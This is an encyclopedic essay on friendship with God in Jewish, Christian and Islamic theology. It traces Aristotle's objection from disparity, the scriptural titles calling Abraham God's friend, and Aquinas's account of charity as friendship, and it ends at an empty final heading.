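# Friendship with God in Christian, Jewish and Islamic Theology

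## Why does friendship with God look impossible?

In Jewish, Christian and Islamic theology, friendship with God means relating to God as a friend and not only as a creature, servant or worshipper. All three religions call Abraham the friend of God, and thinkers in each have used the term for other people too. They have also had to explain how anyone could deserve to be called God's friend.

Judaism, Christianity and Islam all teach that there is one God, who made everything else that exists. They also teach that he is eternal, all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good, and that he depends on nothing outside himself. They disagree about much else, most sharply over the Christian teaching that God is three persons, one of whom became a man, but the shared beliefs are enough to make friendship with God look impossible. Friends are ordinarily rough equals who do things for each other and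 spend time together, and it is hard to see how a human being could have such a relationship with the maker of the universe. The disparity problem is that friendship needs some equality between friends, and God and human beings have none.

The classical form of the objection comes from Aristotle, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC who knew none of the three religions. Medieval Jews, Christians and Muslims all studied him, and his account of friendship among Greeks became a standing challenge to the idea that people can be friends with God.

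### What Aristotle requires of friends

Aristotle devotes two of the ten books of the *Nicomachean Ethics* to friendship. His word for it, *philia*, is broader than the English word and covers the bonds between parents and children, fellow citizens, business partners and shipmates.

Aristotle defines friendship by asking what is missing from things that resemble it. A man may love wine, but it would be ridiculous for him to wish the wine well. At most, he wants it to keep so that he can drink it. A friend wishes the other person good for that person's own sake. This goodwill becomes friendship only when it is returned and both people know of it, since people often think well of someone they have never met. The *Magna Moralia*, a shorter treatise on ethics from Aristotle's circle, gives the example of Darius, king of Persia, towards whom a man could have felt goodwill without being his friend.

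Thomas Aquinas was the thirteenth-century theologian who did most to bring Aristotle into Christian thought. In his commentary on Book VIII, *Friendship*, he observes that any other virtue needs only the act of the virtuous person, but friendship needs the acts of two people who love each other. So a person's devotion to God, however great, is not enough to make them God's friend.

Aristotle also holds that nothing is so characteristic of friends as living together. People who approve of each other but live apart are well disposed rather than actually friends. Distance suspends the activity of a friendship without ending it, though a long absence can make people forget. A friendship extends as far as what the friends have in common. Brothers and comrades share everything, while shipmates share a voyage. Where two parties have nothing in common there is no friendship, as between a craftsman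 and his tool, or a master and his slave, whom Aristotle describes as a living tool. But he thinks one can be friends with a slave as a man, though not as a slave, because any man can share in a system of law or be a party to an agreement.

The last requirement is equality. In the best friendships, between good people who are alike in virtue, each gives the other the same as he gets or something like it. Aristotle distinguishes this friendship of equals from friendship by superiority, such as that of father and son, husband and wife, or ruler and subject, in which each party owes the other something different. Such a friendship lasts if each side gives what it owes and the better party receives more love than he gives. Love in proportion to merit then restores a kind of equality. Aquinas explains that the party who is lower in some excellence has to love that much more, and "the abundance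 of love makes up for the inadequacy of condition."

### The distance of the gods

Aristotle denies in Book VIII, chapter 7 (1158b33–1159a8) that gods and human beings can have a friendship by superiority, although his account of such friendship might lead one to expect an extreme case of it, with the gods far better and human beings loving them all the more.

Aristotle contrasts friendship with justice. A just distribution depends first on merit and only second on equal amounts, so the person with the better claim gets the larger share. In friendship, equality comes first and merit second. Aquinas explains that justice starts with unequal things and makes them equal, whereas friendship is a union that requires equality from the start, so people who are very far apart cannot enter into it. Proportionate love can keep an uneven friendship in balance, but only if the two parties are already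 close enough to be friends.

Aristotle then argues that when the gap between two parties in virtue, wealth or anything else becomes very wide, they stop being friends and do not even expect to be. The gods are his clearest case, since they surpass us most decisively in all good things. He adds that people of much lower rank do not expect to befriend kings, and people of no account do not expect to befriend the best and wisest men. He concedes that nobody can say exactly where the limit lies, because much can be taken away and the friendship can still survive. But when one party is as remote as God is, "the possibility of friendship ceases."

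The vagueness of the limit does not weaken the conclusion, because a god lies beyond any plausible limit. The evidence does not fully support the conclusion, however. Commoners do not expect to befriend kings, but this is evidence of Greek manners, and kings have occasionally had humble friends. Aquinas gives a firmer basis for the case of the gods, explaining that such beings do not keep up friendship with men "so as to converse and live with them." On his account, the obstacles to friendship are both the distance itself and the conversation and shared life it prevents.

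This raises the question of whether friends really wish each other the greatest goods. Being a god seems to be among those goods, but if my friend became a god, he would be too far above me to remain my friend, and I would lose something good. Aristotle answers that to wish someone good for his own sake is to wish it for him as the sort of being he is, so I wish my friend the greatest goods open to a man. He adds that perhaps I do not wish him even all of these, since each of us wishes good to himself most of all. Aquinas treats this second remark as a separate solution, because it would be unreasonable to wish a friend a good that would end our friendship.

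The puzzle concerns two human friends, but it also limits what anyone can say about friendship with God. If a human being can overcome the distance from a god only by becoming one, then on Aristotle's principle that human being is no longer there to enjoy the friendship. The second-century commentator Aspasius thought the case was purely hypothetical, because no man can become a god and no sensible person wishes for the impossible. The Jesuit philosopher Kevin Flannery, in *Can an Aristotelian Consider Himself a Friend of God?*, thinks Aspasius is probably right, but points out that even as a hypothesis it leaves Aristotle with only one way for a man to become a god's friend, which requires him to cease to be a man.

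### Loving Zeus, and needing no one

Two further arguments do not depend on distance. In Book II, chapter 11 of the *Magna Moralia*, which Flannery takes to be a student's record of Aristotle's thought, the writer rejects the common view that people can be friends with gods or with lifeless things such as wine, because friendship exists only where affection can be returned. God does not return it. The writer also denies that humans love God: "it would be strange if one were to say that one loved Zeus."

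The *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle's other major work on ethics, gives a possible reason why a god would not love back. In Book VII, chapter 12, Aristotle asks whether a completely self-sufficient person would have friends, and takes God as the clearest case. God needs nothing, so he will not need a friend, and he will never have what he does not need.

The weak point is the last step, from needing no friend to having none. The *Magna Moralia* (II.15) objects to the same conclusion about people. It argues that the comparison with God is out of place because a self-sufficient man would still want someone to do good to and someone to live with. He would also want a friend in whom to see himself, as in a mirror, since people are poor judges of their own conduct. An all-knowing God would not need a friend for self-knowledge. But a person can wish for someone to do good to out of abundance as easily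 as out of lack, so a theologian might well ascribe that wish to God.

In Book X of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks which virtues we could ascribe to the gods. He thinks it absurd to picture them making contracts and returning deposits. He also rejects generosity, asking whom they would give to and whether they would really have money. Contemplation is the only activity left, so he concludes that the life of a god is a life of thought. Jews, Christians and Muslims believe that God has made covenants with human beings, so they have to reject this picture before they say anything about friendship.

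Yet a few paragraphs later Aristotle calls the philosopher the person dearest to the gods. If the gods care about human affairs, he reasons, they would delight in reason, which is most like them, and would reward those who honour it. Translators differ on how far he accepts that condition. W. D. Ross's "as they are thought to have" reports a common opinion, while Flannery's "as it seems they do" comes closer to an endorsement.

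### Friendship by superiority with a god

Yet in other passages Aristotle treats friendship between gods and men as a fact. In Book VIII, chapter 12, of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he compares the friendship of men towards gods with that of children towards their parents. Each is a relation to something good and superior, because parents and gods have given the greatest benefits: existence, nourishment and education. In the *Eudemian Ethics* (VII.10) he likens the friendship of father and son to that of God towards man, of benefactor towards beneficiary, and of natural ruler towards natural subject. Flannery observes that the first passage describes men's friendship towards the gods, while the second describes God's friendship towards men.

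Flannery does not think Aristotle contradicted himself. He relies on a sentence from the *Eudemian Ethics* (VII.4) about friendship of equals and friendship by superiority: "Both are friendships; those who are friends, however, are friends according to equality." Friendship can therefore exist between parties who are not friends. Flannery illustrates this with Aristotle's remark that a good king cares for his subjects as a shepherd cares for his sheep. Something Aristotle would call friendship can exist between shepherd and flock, but no sheep is the shepherd's friend. Likewise, an Aristotelian may say that a relation of friendship exists between God and himself, but he may not call himself God's friend.

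In Flannery's view, this doesn't have to make God indifferent either. The main evidence for an indifferent God is Book XII of the *Metaphysics*, where Aristotle describes God as thinking whose object is itself. Flannery counters with passages in which God acts benevolently or has power in the world, and he adopts Aquinas's solution that God knows everything else by knowing himself.

The reading fits the *Eudemian Ethics* well but the *Nicomachean Ethics* less well, because there Aristotle writes that some people are friends as equals and others by virtue of one's superiority, and that a better man can make friends with a worse. Unequal people can therefore be friends in the full sense there, and a god is excluded only because he is too distant. The line about Zeus is harder still to fit into Flannery's scheme, since a ban on loving Zeus at all would also rule out friendship by superiority.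 All three treatises reach the conclusion that theologians had to face, that no human being is a god's friend in the way one good person is the friend of another.

A theologian could understand friendship with God as friendship by superiority, in which God gives benefits and creatures return gratitude, but this cannot explain why Abraham in particular has the title of friend, because God has that bond with every creature capable of thanks.

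### The strands of the disparity problem

Aquinas considered the objection in a disputed question on charity, the love of God that grace gives, before answering that grace raises the human friend. The Latin, which Flannery quotes, makes the problem harder than it was in Aristotle, because it describes God as infinitely distant and not just a great way off, like Aristotle's gods. I might hope to make up for a superior's finite distance by loving more, but no amount of extra love could make up for an infinite distance.

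Four difficulties are tangled together here, and they can come apart.

*Unequal power and worth.* God surpasses human beings in every good, and friendship, on Aristotle's account, has to start from near-equality.

People seem to have nothing to give God in return. Unequal friends are supposed to give each other what they owe in proportion to their inequality. But a God who needs nothing cannot benefit from a gift, and if he created everything, whatever a person offers him was already his.

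Friends spend their days together and have things in common, but God and humans do not seem to share a life in this way. Aristotle's gods only contemplate, and a God without a body does not obviously share any of the activities that fill a human day.

*No return of love.* The *Magna Moralia* denies that Zeus can return human love. Readers of the Jewish, Christian and Islamic scriptures cannot simply agree, because all three describe God's love. These readers have to explain what love could be in someone who lacks nothing.

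Resolving one of these difficulties may leave the others in place. A servant can share much of his master's life without being his equal. Aristotle mentions mothers who give up their children for others to raise and go on loving them, content to see them do well, though the children do not know them and cannot love them in return. The puzzle about wishing a friend to be a god also means that any way of closing the gap between God and a human being must leave the human friend human.

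Theologians have given five main kinds of answer:

- God raises the human friend, by giving that person a share in his own life.
- God comes down, and lives among human beings as one of them.
- God binds himself by covenant, an agreement that puts obligations on both sides.
- God's love has a special meaning, which implies no need or weakness in him.
- The two become one, and no distance is left between them.

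## What do the scriptures mean when they call Abraham God's friend?

The theologians who gave these answers started from a few short passages of scripture. Genesis tells how God promised Abraham land and descendants and later ordered him to sacrifice his son Isaac, but it never calls him God's friend. The title appears twice in later books of the Hebrew Bible, once in the New Testament and once in the Qur'an. The Hebrew and Arabic words translated as "friend" do not mean quite what the English word means.

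### Who loves whom in the Hebrew

In Isaiah 41:8 God comforts the Israelites, whom the Babylonians had conquered and deported, and calls them his servant, his chosen people and the offspring of "Abraham, my friend". In 2 Chronicles 20:7 an army is marching on Judah, and King Jehoshaphat reminds God that he gave the land for ever to the descendants of "Abraham your friend". In both passages the speaker brings up the title because it gives Abraham's descendants a claim on God's protection.

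The Hebrew word in both Isaiah and Chronicles is *ohev*, a participle meaning "one who loves". The form in Isaiah literally means "my lover", or someone who loves me. Robert Young kept "my lover" in his literal translation, which OpenBible's *Isaiah 41:8* lists beside versions that have "my friend". Grammatically, Abraham is the one who loves. Hebrew has a separate word for a person whom someone else loves, and neither writer used it. The ancient Greek translators of the Hebrew Bible reversed the direction, with "whom I loved" in Isaiah and "your beloved" in Chronicles. The Common English Bible, one of the versions on Bible Gateway, also has "whom I love". In their handbook for translators, reprinted on translation.bible, Graham Ogden and Jan Sterk call "whom I love" the literal sense, although the Hebrew form means "who loves me".

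Most translators render *ohev* as "friend", which leaves open who loves whom. This is fair, because Hebrew writers also use the word for ordinary friends, such as those Haman calls together in Esther. But an *ohev* may not be loved in return, so the word alone does not show that the friendship meets Aristotle's condition that friends return each other's goodwill. In Isaiah, God returns Abraham's love by promising to strengthen and help his descendants.

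Moses comes close to being called God's friend in Exodus 33:11, where God speaks to him face to face, as a man speaks to his friend. The Hebrew word here is *rea*, a companion or neighbour, and the comparison is to the way friends talk. Aristotle thought that friends live together and share conversation, and this verse is nearer to that than anything in the verses about Abraham. But even here the closeness is limited, because later in the chapter God tells Moses that no one can see his face and live.

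### Love as loyalty to an overlord

A modern argument about Deuteronomy has changed how scholars read the Hebrew word. Deuteronomy 6:5 commands the Israelites to love God with all their heart, soul and might, but it is hard to see how anyone could love on command. William Moran (1963), in *The Ancient Near Eastern Background of the Love of God in Deuteronomy*, looked for the answer in treaties between a great king and a lesser one, his vassal, which also demand love. Esarhaddon, who ruled Assyria in the early seventh century BC, ordered his vassals to love his son Assurbanipal as themselves, so that they would stay loyal to Assurbanipal after Esarhaddon died. He wanted them to obey his son and serve no other overlord, and he can't have expected them all to grow fond of him. Moran concluded that Israel, too, had to express its love "in loyalty, in service, and in unqualified obedience".

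Moran was writing about Israel's duty, but his reading bears on Abraham's title because the same participle appears in Deuteronomy 7:9. *Loving God Beyond the Way You Love Ashurbanipal* explains that in this verse God keeps his covenant with those who love him and keep his commandments. Hebrew writers also use the participle in diplomacy. In 1 Kings 5, Hiram, king of Tyre, has always been an *ohev* of David, and he later makes a treaty with David's son Solomon. "Abraham my friend" could therefore mean something close to "Abraham, who was loyal to me".

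On this reading, Abraham and God have what Aristotle called a friendship by superiority, like that of ruler and subject. God is the benefactor of every creature, so such a friendship seemed unable to explain why Abraham in particular has the title. Loyalty partly explains it, because a vassal can keep faith or break it, and Abraham kept it when others did not. But Abraham is then not God's friend in the way that one good person is the friend of another.

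Scholars still argue over which treaties Deuteronomy most resembles. In *Comparing Contexts Of "Love" In Ancient Near Eastern Treaties And Covenants*, Joey Sungman Woo thinks Hittite treaties of the late second millennium BC are much closer than Assyrian ones. The question matters a great deal for dating Deuteronomy but less for the meaning of love, since the love Woo compares in both groups of treaties consists in loyalty.

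Whether such love is only loyalty is another matter. Jon Levenson (2016), in *The Shema and the Commandment to Love God in Its Ancient Contexts*, accepts Moran's comparison and argues that the love is affection as well as duty. He notes that overlords had to love their vassals too, although, as Homiletix's *The Love of God* observes in reviewing his book on the subject, the two sides did not owe each other the same things. He then gives several reasons for thinking that the word had emotional force:

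- Moses is addressing a people who keep rebelling. To bring them back he has to move them, and a technical term for obedience would not do this.
- Israel's devotion rests on gratitude. Straight after the command to love God, Moses warns the people not to forget who gave them cities, cisterns and vineyards that they did not make.
- In Deuteronomy 7:7 the verb for God setting his heart on Israel is *hashaq*. Elsewhere it describes a soldier who wants to marry a captive woman, and the prince Shechem's desire for Jacob's daughter Dinah.

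These reasons are not equally strong. A speaker can bring rebels back by fear as well as by affection, and Deuteronomy has a long chapter of curses for those who disobey. The verb *hashaq* is good evidence of God's passion, but not of what Israel was supposed to feel. The argument from gratitude is the best of the three on that point, because someone who obeys a treaty only out of prudence is not grateful. Levenson's account also explains why the Torah has laws about nearly everything, while the treaties have few terms, mostly against dealing with rival kings. An Israelite could show love for God in everyday matters, and an offence against another person was also a betrayal of God. If Abraham was an *ohev* in this sense, the title describes someone devoted to God who proved it by what he did.

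### How early Jewish writers explained the title

Neither Isaiah nor Chronicles explains how Abraham got the title, so later Jewish writers looked for a reason in his life. *Jubilees*, a retelling of Genesis from the second century BC, connects it with the burial of his wife Sarah. God has promised Abraham the whole land, yet he has to beg the local people for a grave. He doesn't mention the promise and, in the older translation of *Jubilees 19*, refuses to take the plot for free and pays in full. *Jubilees* counts this as his tenth test. Because he proved faithful, he "was recorded on the heavenly tablets as the friend of the Lord", in the newer translation printed in intertextual.bible's *Texts in Conversation*.

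Todd Hanneken's *Ten-Times-Tested Abraham in the Book of Jubilees* shows how hard it is to find ten tests in *Jubilees*. The tests include the move to a new land and its famine, the wealth of kings, the abduction of Sarah, circumcision, the sending away of Hagar and her son Ishmael, the command to sacrifice Isaac, and Sarah's burial, but it is easier to count seven than ten. Hanneken thinks that "ten times" was a conventional way of saying "thoroughly". He also contrasts *Jubilees* with Genesis 22, the only chapter of Genesis in which God explicitly tests Abraham. There the test is a single decision to obey, while in *Jubilees* every hardship is a test, and Abraham passes by staying faithful and patient. So he becomes God's friend by trusting God while the promise is still unfulfilled. The tests do not earn him God's love, since there is already talk in heaven that the Lord loves him before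 the command to sacrifice Isaac.

The *Damascus Document*, the work of a strict Jewish sect, survives in copies from a Cairo synagogue and from among the Dead Sea Scrolls. Its author says more bluntly that Abraham became God's friend because he kept God's commandments and did not follow "the will of his own spirit". The author contrasts him with those who did follow their own will, from the fallen angels and their giant sons to the Israelites who died in the desert. Friendship here means obeying God rather than one's own will, and nothing suggests that the friend might bring God wishes of his own. English translators disagree about the title here too. Edward Cook has "friends of God" for Isaac and Jacob, while the version that Eli Lizorkin-Eyzenberg quotes in *Sabbath Keeping in Qumran* has "lovers of God".

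Philo, a Jewish philosopher in Alexandria in the first century AD, knew Greek philosophy well, and his explanation is closer to Aristotle's idea of friendship because each side gives something. In *De Abrahamo*, he uses the Greek word *pistis*, which means both trust and a pledge that makes trust possible. Abraham gave God *pistis*, and God, admiring him for it, gave *pistis* in return by swearing an oath to keep his promises. Philo writes that God was then speaking with Abraham no longer as God with a man, "but as one friend with another". He adds that God's word is already as good as an oath, so God swore only to make Abraham's mind firmer. The exchange is still uneven, since Abraham needs the pledge and God doesn't need the trust, but trust is something a human being can give to God.

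Philo also presents the love between God and the patriarchs as mutual. In one translation of *On Abraham*, he calls Abraham, Isaac and Jacob "God-lovers and God-beloved", and he takes the fact that God chose to be called "God of Abraham, Isaac and Jacob" as a sign that God returned their affection. In *De Sobrietate*, Philo contrasts the friend with the slave. He argues that God is lord of the visible world, but a saviour and benefactor, not a master, to what is good and wise. As proof he quotes Genesis 18:17, where God asks about hiding his plans from Abraham. His quotation includes the words "who is dear to me", but the Hebrew has no such phrase, and the usual Greek text calls Abraham God's servant. The contrast with slavery is therefore Philo's emphasis more than the Bible's. In Isaiah, God calls Israel his servant and Abraham his friend in the same sentence, with no sign that the two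 ideas conflict.

In *On the Life of Moses*, Philo extends the idea to Moses using a Greek proverb, also quoted by Aristotle, that friends have everything in common. Philo says God treated Moses as a partner in his own possessions, so the elements obeyed Moses as their master. This is a daring use of the proverb, because a human being has nothing of his own to share in return.

### Faith and works in the letter of James

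The New Testament letter of James calls Abraham God's friend using *philos*, the ordinary Greek word for a friend and the one Aristotle uses. James argues that faith without deeds is not enough. He quotes Genesis 15:6, which says that Abraham believed God and God counted it to him as righteousness, and adds "and he was called God's friend". James thinks this faith became complete only when Abraham offered Isaac on the altar.

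Those last words are not in Genesis, or in the Greek versions of Isaiah and Chronicles. The New Testament scholar Richard Bauckham, in a passage from his *Wisdom of James* reprinted on intertextual.bible, takes them as evidence that James was drawing on Jewish interpretation. That tradition connected the title with Abraham's tests, above all his willingness to sacrifice the son he loved out of love for God. If Bauckham is right, James means by friendship much what the author of *Jubilees* meant, a faith that holds under trial. James 4:4, where anyone who wants to be a friend of the world becomes an enemy of God, also supports Moran's idea of exclusive loyalty.

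### Khalil: a friend, or someone in need?

In the Qur'an, the title appears in an argument about which religion is best. Ibn Kathir, a fourteenth-century Sunni scholar whose commentary is in TafsirQ's *Surah An-Nisaa Verse 125*, tells how Jews, Christians and Muslims each claimed the best right to God and were told that their wishes would not settle the matter. Verse 4:125 follows with the question of who could be better in religion than someone who submits to God, does good and follows the religion of Abraham, whom God took as *khalil*. According to the next verse, everything in the heavens and on earth belongs to God. Ibn Kathir explains that everyone is God's property and servant, so nobody should suppose God has found an equal in Abraham.

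Arabic scholars have disagreed about the root of *khalil*, and the choice affects the disparity problem. Most commentators derive it from *khulla*, intimate friendship, but others derive it from *khalla*, need or poverty, so that the title means "the one who is in need of God". WikiShia's *Khalil Allah (Title)* gives the twentieth-century Shi'i commentator Tabataba'i as an example of the second view. He relies on a hadith, a report from the early Muslim community, in which Abraham has the title because he asked only God for help.

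The derivation from need is attractive to a theologian because it puts all the need on Abraham's side and implies nothing about God. Every creature needs God, so Tabataba'i has to add that Abraham took his needs to God alone. But the derivation fits awkwardly with the verse, which says that God *took* Abraham as *khalil*. God might choose a friend, but he does not need to choose anyone to be dependent on him. Al-Zamakhshari, a twelfth-century commentator, kept the meaning "friend" without implying that God has friends as people do. He read the word as a metaphor for God singling Abraham out and honouring him as one friend honours another. Some early theologians went further and denied that God had taken a *khalil* at all.

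Even commentators who accept the meaning "friend" disagree, as translators of Isaiah do, about whether it refers to Abraham's love for God or God's love for Abraham. Al-Mahalli, a fifteenth-century commentator quoted on Hadith Unlocked, describes Abraham as God's elect, "one whose love for Him is pure". Ibn Kathir thinks Abraham received the title because his obedience earned him God's great love.

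Al-Wahidi, an eleventh-century commentator whose work TafsirQ also carries, says that scholars disagree about why God chose Abraham as a friend. In one report, Muhammad asks the angel Gabriel for the reason, and Gabriel answers that Abraham fed people. The longest report is set during a drought, when hungry people gather at Abraham's door. He sends his servants to a friend in Egypt who supplies him with grain every year. The friend refuses, saying that he would have helped Abraham himself but cannot feed everyone else. Ashamed to return with nothing, the servants fill their sacks with sand. While Abraham sleeps, Sarah opens the sacks and finds fine white flour. When he wakes to the smell of bread, she tells him that the flour came from his Egyptian friend. He replies that it came from his friend Allah, and that day God chooses him as a friend.

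The story combines two reasons for Abraham's title that other reports keep separate, his hospitality and his reliance on God. It also contrasts a human friend's limited help with God's unlimited help. Abraham, who has nothing left to give, calls God his friend before God gives him the title. The Shi'i hadith collections also attribute the title to his frequent prostration, his prayer at night and his never turning a poor person away.

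### Is the beloved above the friend?

Muslims regard Muhammad as the greatest of the prophets, so it would be strange if Abraham held an honour that Muhammad lacked. In several hadiths, Muhammad claims the same title. In a report that Ibn Kathir takes from al-Bukhari and Muslim, whose collections Sunni Muslims trust most, Muhammad says in his last speech that if he were to take a *khalil* from the people of the earth, it would be Abu Bakr, his close companion and later the first caliph, but that he is himself the *khalil* of God. In the version from Amrayn's *Sunan Ibn Majah 93*, he says he has no need of the friendship of any *khalil*. In the version from al-Nasa'i on Hadith Unlocked, he says that he has had brothers and friends among his followers, but that God has taken him as *khalil* just as he took Abraham. A *khalil* is therefore more than a friend, and nobody can be God's *khalil*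 and have a human one as well. The hadith also counts against deriving the word from need, since Muhammad could hardly have meant that he would have chosen Abu Bakr as his dependant.

Al-Wahidi includes a report that conflicts with this one, in which every prophet has a *khalil* and Muhammad's is Abu Bakr. The version in the two great collections is more authoritative and makes better sense of the refusal.

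A second attempt to raise Muhammad above Abraham uses a different word, *habib*, "beloved". In another of al-Wahidi's reports, God chose Abraham as his friend (*khalil*), Moses as the one he talked with and Muhammad as his beloved, and then swore to prefer his beloved to the other two. Ibn Kathir, however, holds that *khalil* is the highest grade of love. An Indonesian commentary on the same TafsirQ page agrees, and its author writes that only Abraham and Muhammad reached that grade, while God gives ordinary love, *mahabba*, to Muslims in general.

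Ibn Kathir's side has the better case. In the Qur'an, God loves many people, including those who do good and those who are patient, so being loved by God cannot by itself place someone above the *khalil*. There is also much less reason to rank *habib* above *khalil* if Muhammad is God's *khalil* too, as the better-attested hadiths report.

### Reward, gift or office

Most writers who give a reason say Abraham earned the title by keeping the commandments, passing tests, feeding the hungry or asking only God for help. This explains why God chose him, but it makes the title more like a king's reward to a servant than Aristotle's best kind of friendship, in which each friend loves the other for the other's own sake.

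Levenson describes God's love as a gift. Commonweal's *Love God* summarises his view as saying that God falls in love with Israel, or with Abraham, and shows kindness before they have done anything to deserve it. This is more like the way people make friends, but it can look arbitrary. Levenson replies that a man does not wrong other women by loving his wife in a special way, even if some surpass her. The reply works for a husband but is less convincing for God, who also made the people he did not choose and will judge them.

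The title can also be an office, with duties and benefits for others. In a Shi'i hadith from Ja'far al-Sadiq, the sixth imam, God took Abraham as a servant, then as a prophet, a messenger and a friend, and finally made him an imam, or leader of the people. Friendship here ranks above prophethood but below the imamate. Ibn Kathir describes Abraham as a leader whose conduct people should imitate. Isaiah and Chronicles also give the title a public use, linking it to God's protection of Israel, a nation that did not yet exist in Abraham's lifetime.

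Jewish and Christian writers were more willing than Muslims to extend the title to others. In the *Damascus Document*, Isaac and Jacob are also friends of God because they kept the same commandments, and God loves those who follow them. In *Jubilees* 30, Levi, the ancestor of Israel's priests, is recorded on the heavenly tablets as a friend. James's warning about friendship with the world implies that any believer may choose to be God's friend instead, and Philo calls any wise man a friend of God. Sunni commentators such as Ibn Kathir reserve *khalil* for Abraham and Muhammad, though some Shi'i hadiths and prayers also give the title to Ali, Muhammad's cousin and son-in-law, and to Ali's son Husayn. Muslims used a different word, *wali*, for the many other people they believed to be close to God.

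## Can a human being be raised to the level that friendship requires?

Unlike Philo and James, who allowed any wise or faithful person to be God's friend, Aquinas set out to show that such a friendship meets Aristotle's conditions. According to *A Thomistic Model of Friendship with God as Deification* (2018), he wrote his most detailed account of friendship in the same period as his commentaries on the *Nicomachean Ethics* and the Gospel of John. The two books are hard to reconcile because Aristotle denies that a god can be a man's friend, while in John's Gospel Jesus, whom Christians believe to be God, calls his disciples friends. Aquinas answers that God raises human beings by giving them charity, a love for God that they could not have produced by themselves, and with it a share in his own life.

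### From goodwill to friendship

Aquinas argues that charity is friendship in the *Summa Theologiae*, his long textbook of theology, in the first article of the question on *Charity, Considered in Itself*. The article follows the fixed form of the *Summa*, in which Aquinas lists objections to his view, quotes an authority in its favour, gives his own argument and then answers the objections. The authority here is John 15:15, where Jesus says he will call the disciples friends and not servants.

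His own argument has five steps:

1. Love counts as friendship only if it includes goodwill. Aquinas repeats Aristotle's example of wine, which people love only for their own enjoyment.
2. The goodwill has to be mutual, because "friendship is between friend and friend".
3. Mutual goodwill rests on some *communicatio*, the sharing of a good or a life.
4. God shares his own happiness with human beings. Aquinas quotes Paul, who tells the Corinthians that God has called them into the fellowship of his Son.
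5. Some friendship must therefore rest on this sharing, and charity is the love that rests on it.

Aquinas concludes that charity is *amicitia quaedam*, "a certain kind of friendship" of man for God. The English translation beside the Latin reads only "the friendship of man for God". It omits *quaedam*, and with it the hint that this friendship may differ from others.

Aquinas takes everything up to the shared good from Aristotle, and the claim that God shares his happiness from Paul. He offers no argument for that claim that a reader without Christian faith would have to accept. Nor does he argue separately that God loves human beings, perhaps because he thought that giving someone a share in one's own happiness is already a way of wishing that person good. *Treatise on Charity*, a set of teaching notes on this part of the *Summa*, calls the foundation of the friendship a "purely divine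 initiative". God has to begin the friendship, and human beings love him in return.

The argument depends on what *communicatio* means. Don Adams (1994), in *Loving God and One's Neighbor*, translates it as "association" and notes that it was the usual Latin word for Aristotle's *koinonia*. Citizens associate for the sake of a good society, relatives for a good family and travellers for a good journey. Piotr Roszak (2016), in *Caridad en cuanto "amistad eclesial" en Tomás de Aquino*, explains that the word can mean either sharing in something or making someone able to share in it, and that Aquinas uses both senses. Aristotle's shipmates share a voyage that neither gave to the other, whereas God gives the human friend both the happiness they share and the ability to receive it. Roszak adds that this is the Trinity's own happiness, that of the three persons whom Christians believe to be one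 God.

Aquinas also thinks that every creature, even one without a mind, has a natural friendship with God, because it tends towards him as its cause and highest good. This bond, like friendship by superiority, cannot explain what is special about God's friends. Charity explains it, because only beings with reason are capable of charity and not all of them have it.

### Three objections, and one that is missing

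The objections in this article all come from Aristotle. The first is that friends live together, but according to the Book of Daniel the gods do not dwell with men. Aquinas answers that human beings have two lives. They have no dealings with God or the angels in the outward life of the body and the senses, but they do in the life of the mind, though imperfectly for now. He quotes Paul's "Our conversation is in heaven", where the Latin *conversatio* means a shared way of living more than talk. The fellowship will be complete when God's servants "shall see His face", a sight that God refused to Moses. Charity in this life is therefore imperfect too.

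*A Thomistic Model of Friendship with God as Deification* supports this reply with Aquinas's teaching that God is present in all things because he causes them to exist, sees them and can act on them. But God is present to stones in the same way, so this presence is at most a precondition of living together. The reply has to rest on fellowship in the mind, which Aquinas admits has only begun. Aristotle accepted that friends can remain friends while apart, but such friends had usually met before they were separated.

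The other objections concern people who seem unsuited to friendship. Friendship requires love to be returned, but charity includes the enemies Jesus commands his followers to love. And if friendships rest on pleasure, usefulness or virtue, charity does not seem to be friendship, since Christians should not love one another for pleasure or profit, and sinners are not virtuous. Aquinas answers both objections in the same way. A man loves his friend's children, servants and anyone else who belongs to his friend, even if they hurt or hate him. Charity is friendship with God, who is virtuous and loves in return, and it extends to enemies and sinners because they belong to God.

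Aquinas does not raise the problem of disparity in the *Summa*. *Treatise on Charity* presents the objection about living together as one about unequal dignity, but Aquinas's wording concerns only where God and the angels dwell. Perhaps he thought his reply about the life of the mind had also dealt with disparity, since his commentary on Aristotle cites both distance and the lack of a shared life as obstacles to friendship. If so, the *Summa* leaves half of the problem unanswered, since two people can share a conversation and still be very unequal.

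### The man who "becomes God"

Aquinas addresses the disparity problem in another work, the disputed question *On Charity* (translated in 1960). In the second article, he asks whether charity is a virtue. The fifteenth objection is that charity is supposed to be a friendship, but God and human beings are infinitely unequal and so cannot be friends. Charity therefore does not seem to be a virtue.

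Aquinas accepts that friendship needs equality and that a human being, considered simply as human, is not equal to God. But he argues that human beings need not remain as far from God as they are by nature. Charity, he says, belongs to man not as man but in so far as, by sharing in grace, *fit Deus*, "he becomes God", and a son of God. As proof he quotes the First Letter of John, where the Father's love makes people children of God in fact as well as in name. Flannery adds an exclamation mark when he quotes the bold Latin phrase, while Lottie Kendzierski's English translation softens it to "becoming … like to God". Flannery also notices that Aquinas did not reply that Aristotle allows some unequal friendships. That reply would have given him only friendship by superiority, which is less than he wanted.

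In his main argument in the same article, he compares the change to becoming a citizen. A man admitted to a city as a citizen needs new virtues to do a citizen's work and love the city's good. By grace, God admits people to the heavenly Jerusalem, the society of those who are happy in seeing and enjoying him, and they need new virtues for that life. The comparison shows how someone can gain a new standing, with new abilities and duties, and remain the same person. But it understates the change, because a foreigner who becomes an Athenian already shared the Athenians' nature, whereas nobody naturally shares God's.

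Theologians call the larger change deification. Aquinas understands it as participation, which means having in a partial and borrowed way what something else has fully and by nature. One of his examples is sunlit air, which really is bright but gets its light from the sun and remains air. He does not mean that anyone becomes a second God or merges with God. When an objector quotes Paul's statement that whoever is joined to the Lord is one spirit with him, Aquinas replies that this is a unity of affection between lover and beloved, not of substance.

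*A Thomistic Model of Friendship with God as Deification* gives a second example, a child who resembles a parent, and then adds a restriction that applies to neither example. Lit air has something in common with the sun in the ordinary sense, but Aquinas denies that any word applies to God and a creature in exactly the same sense. When he attributes charity to both, he is therefore using an analogy. Their charity is related, because God's causes the human being's, but not the same. The article illustrates this with God's anger. People call God angry when he rains fire on Sodom because he acts as an angry man might, although he has no passions.

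The anger example makes the likeness seem too weak, because if God were a friend only in the way that he is angry, he would merely behave as a friend does. The example of lit air is better, because the air's likeness to the sun is real and comes from the sun itself. But air does nothing with the light and cannot love the sun in return, and friendship requires the person who receives God's gift to do something with it.

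### Whose love is it?

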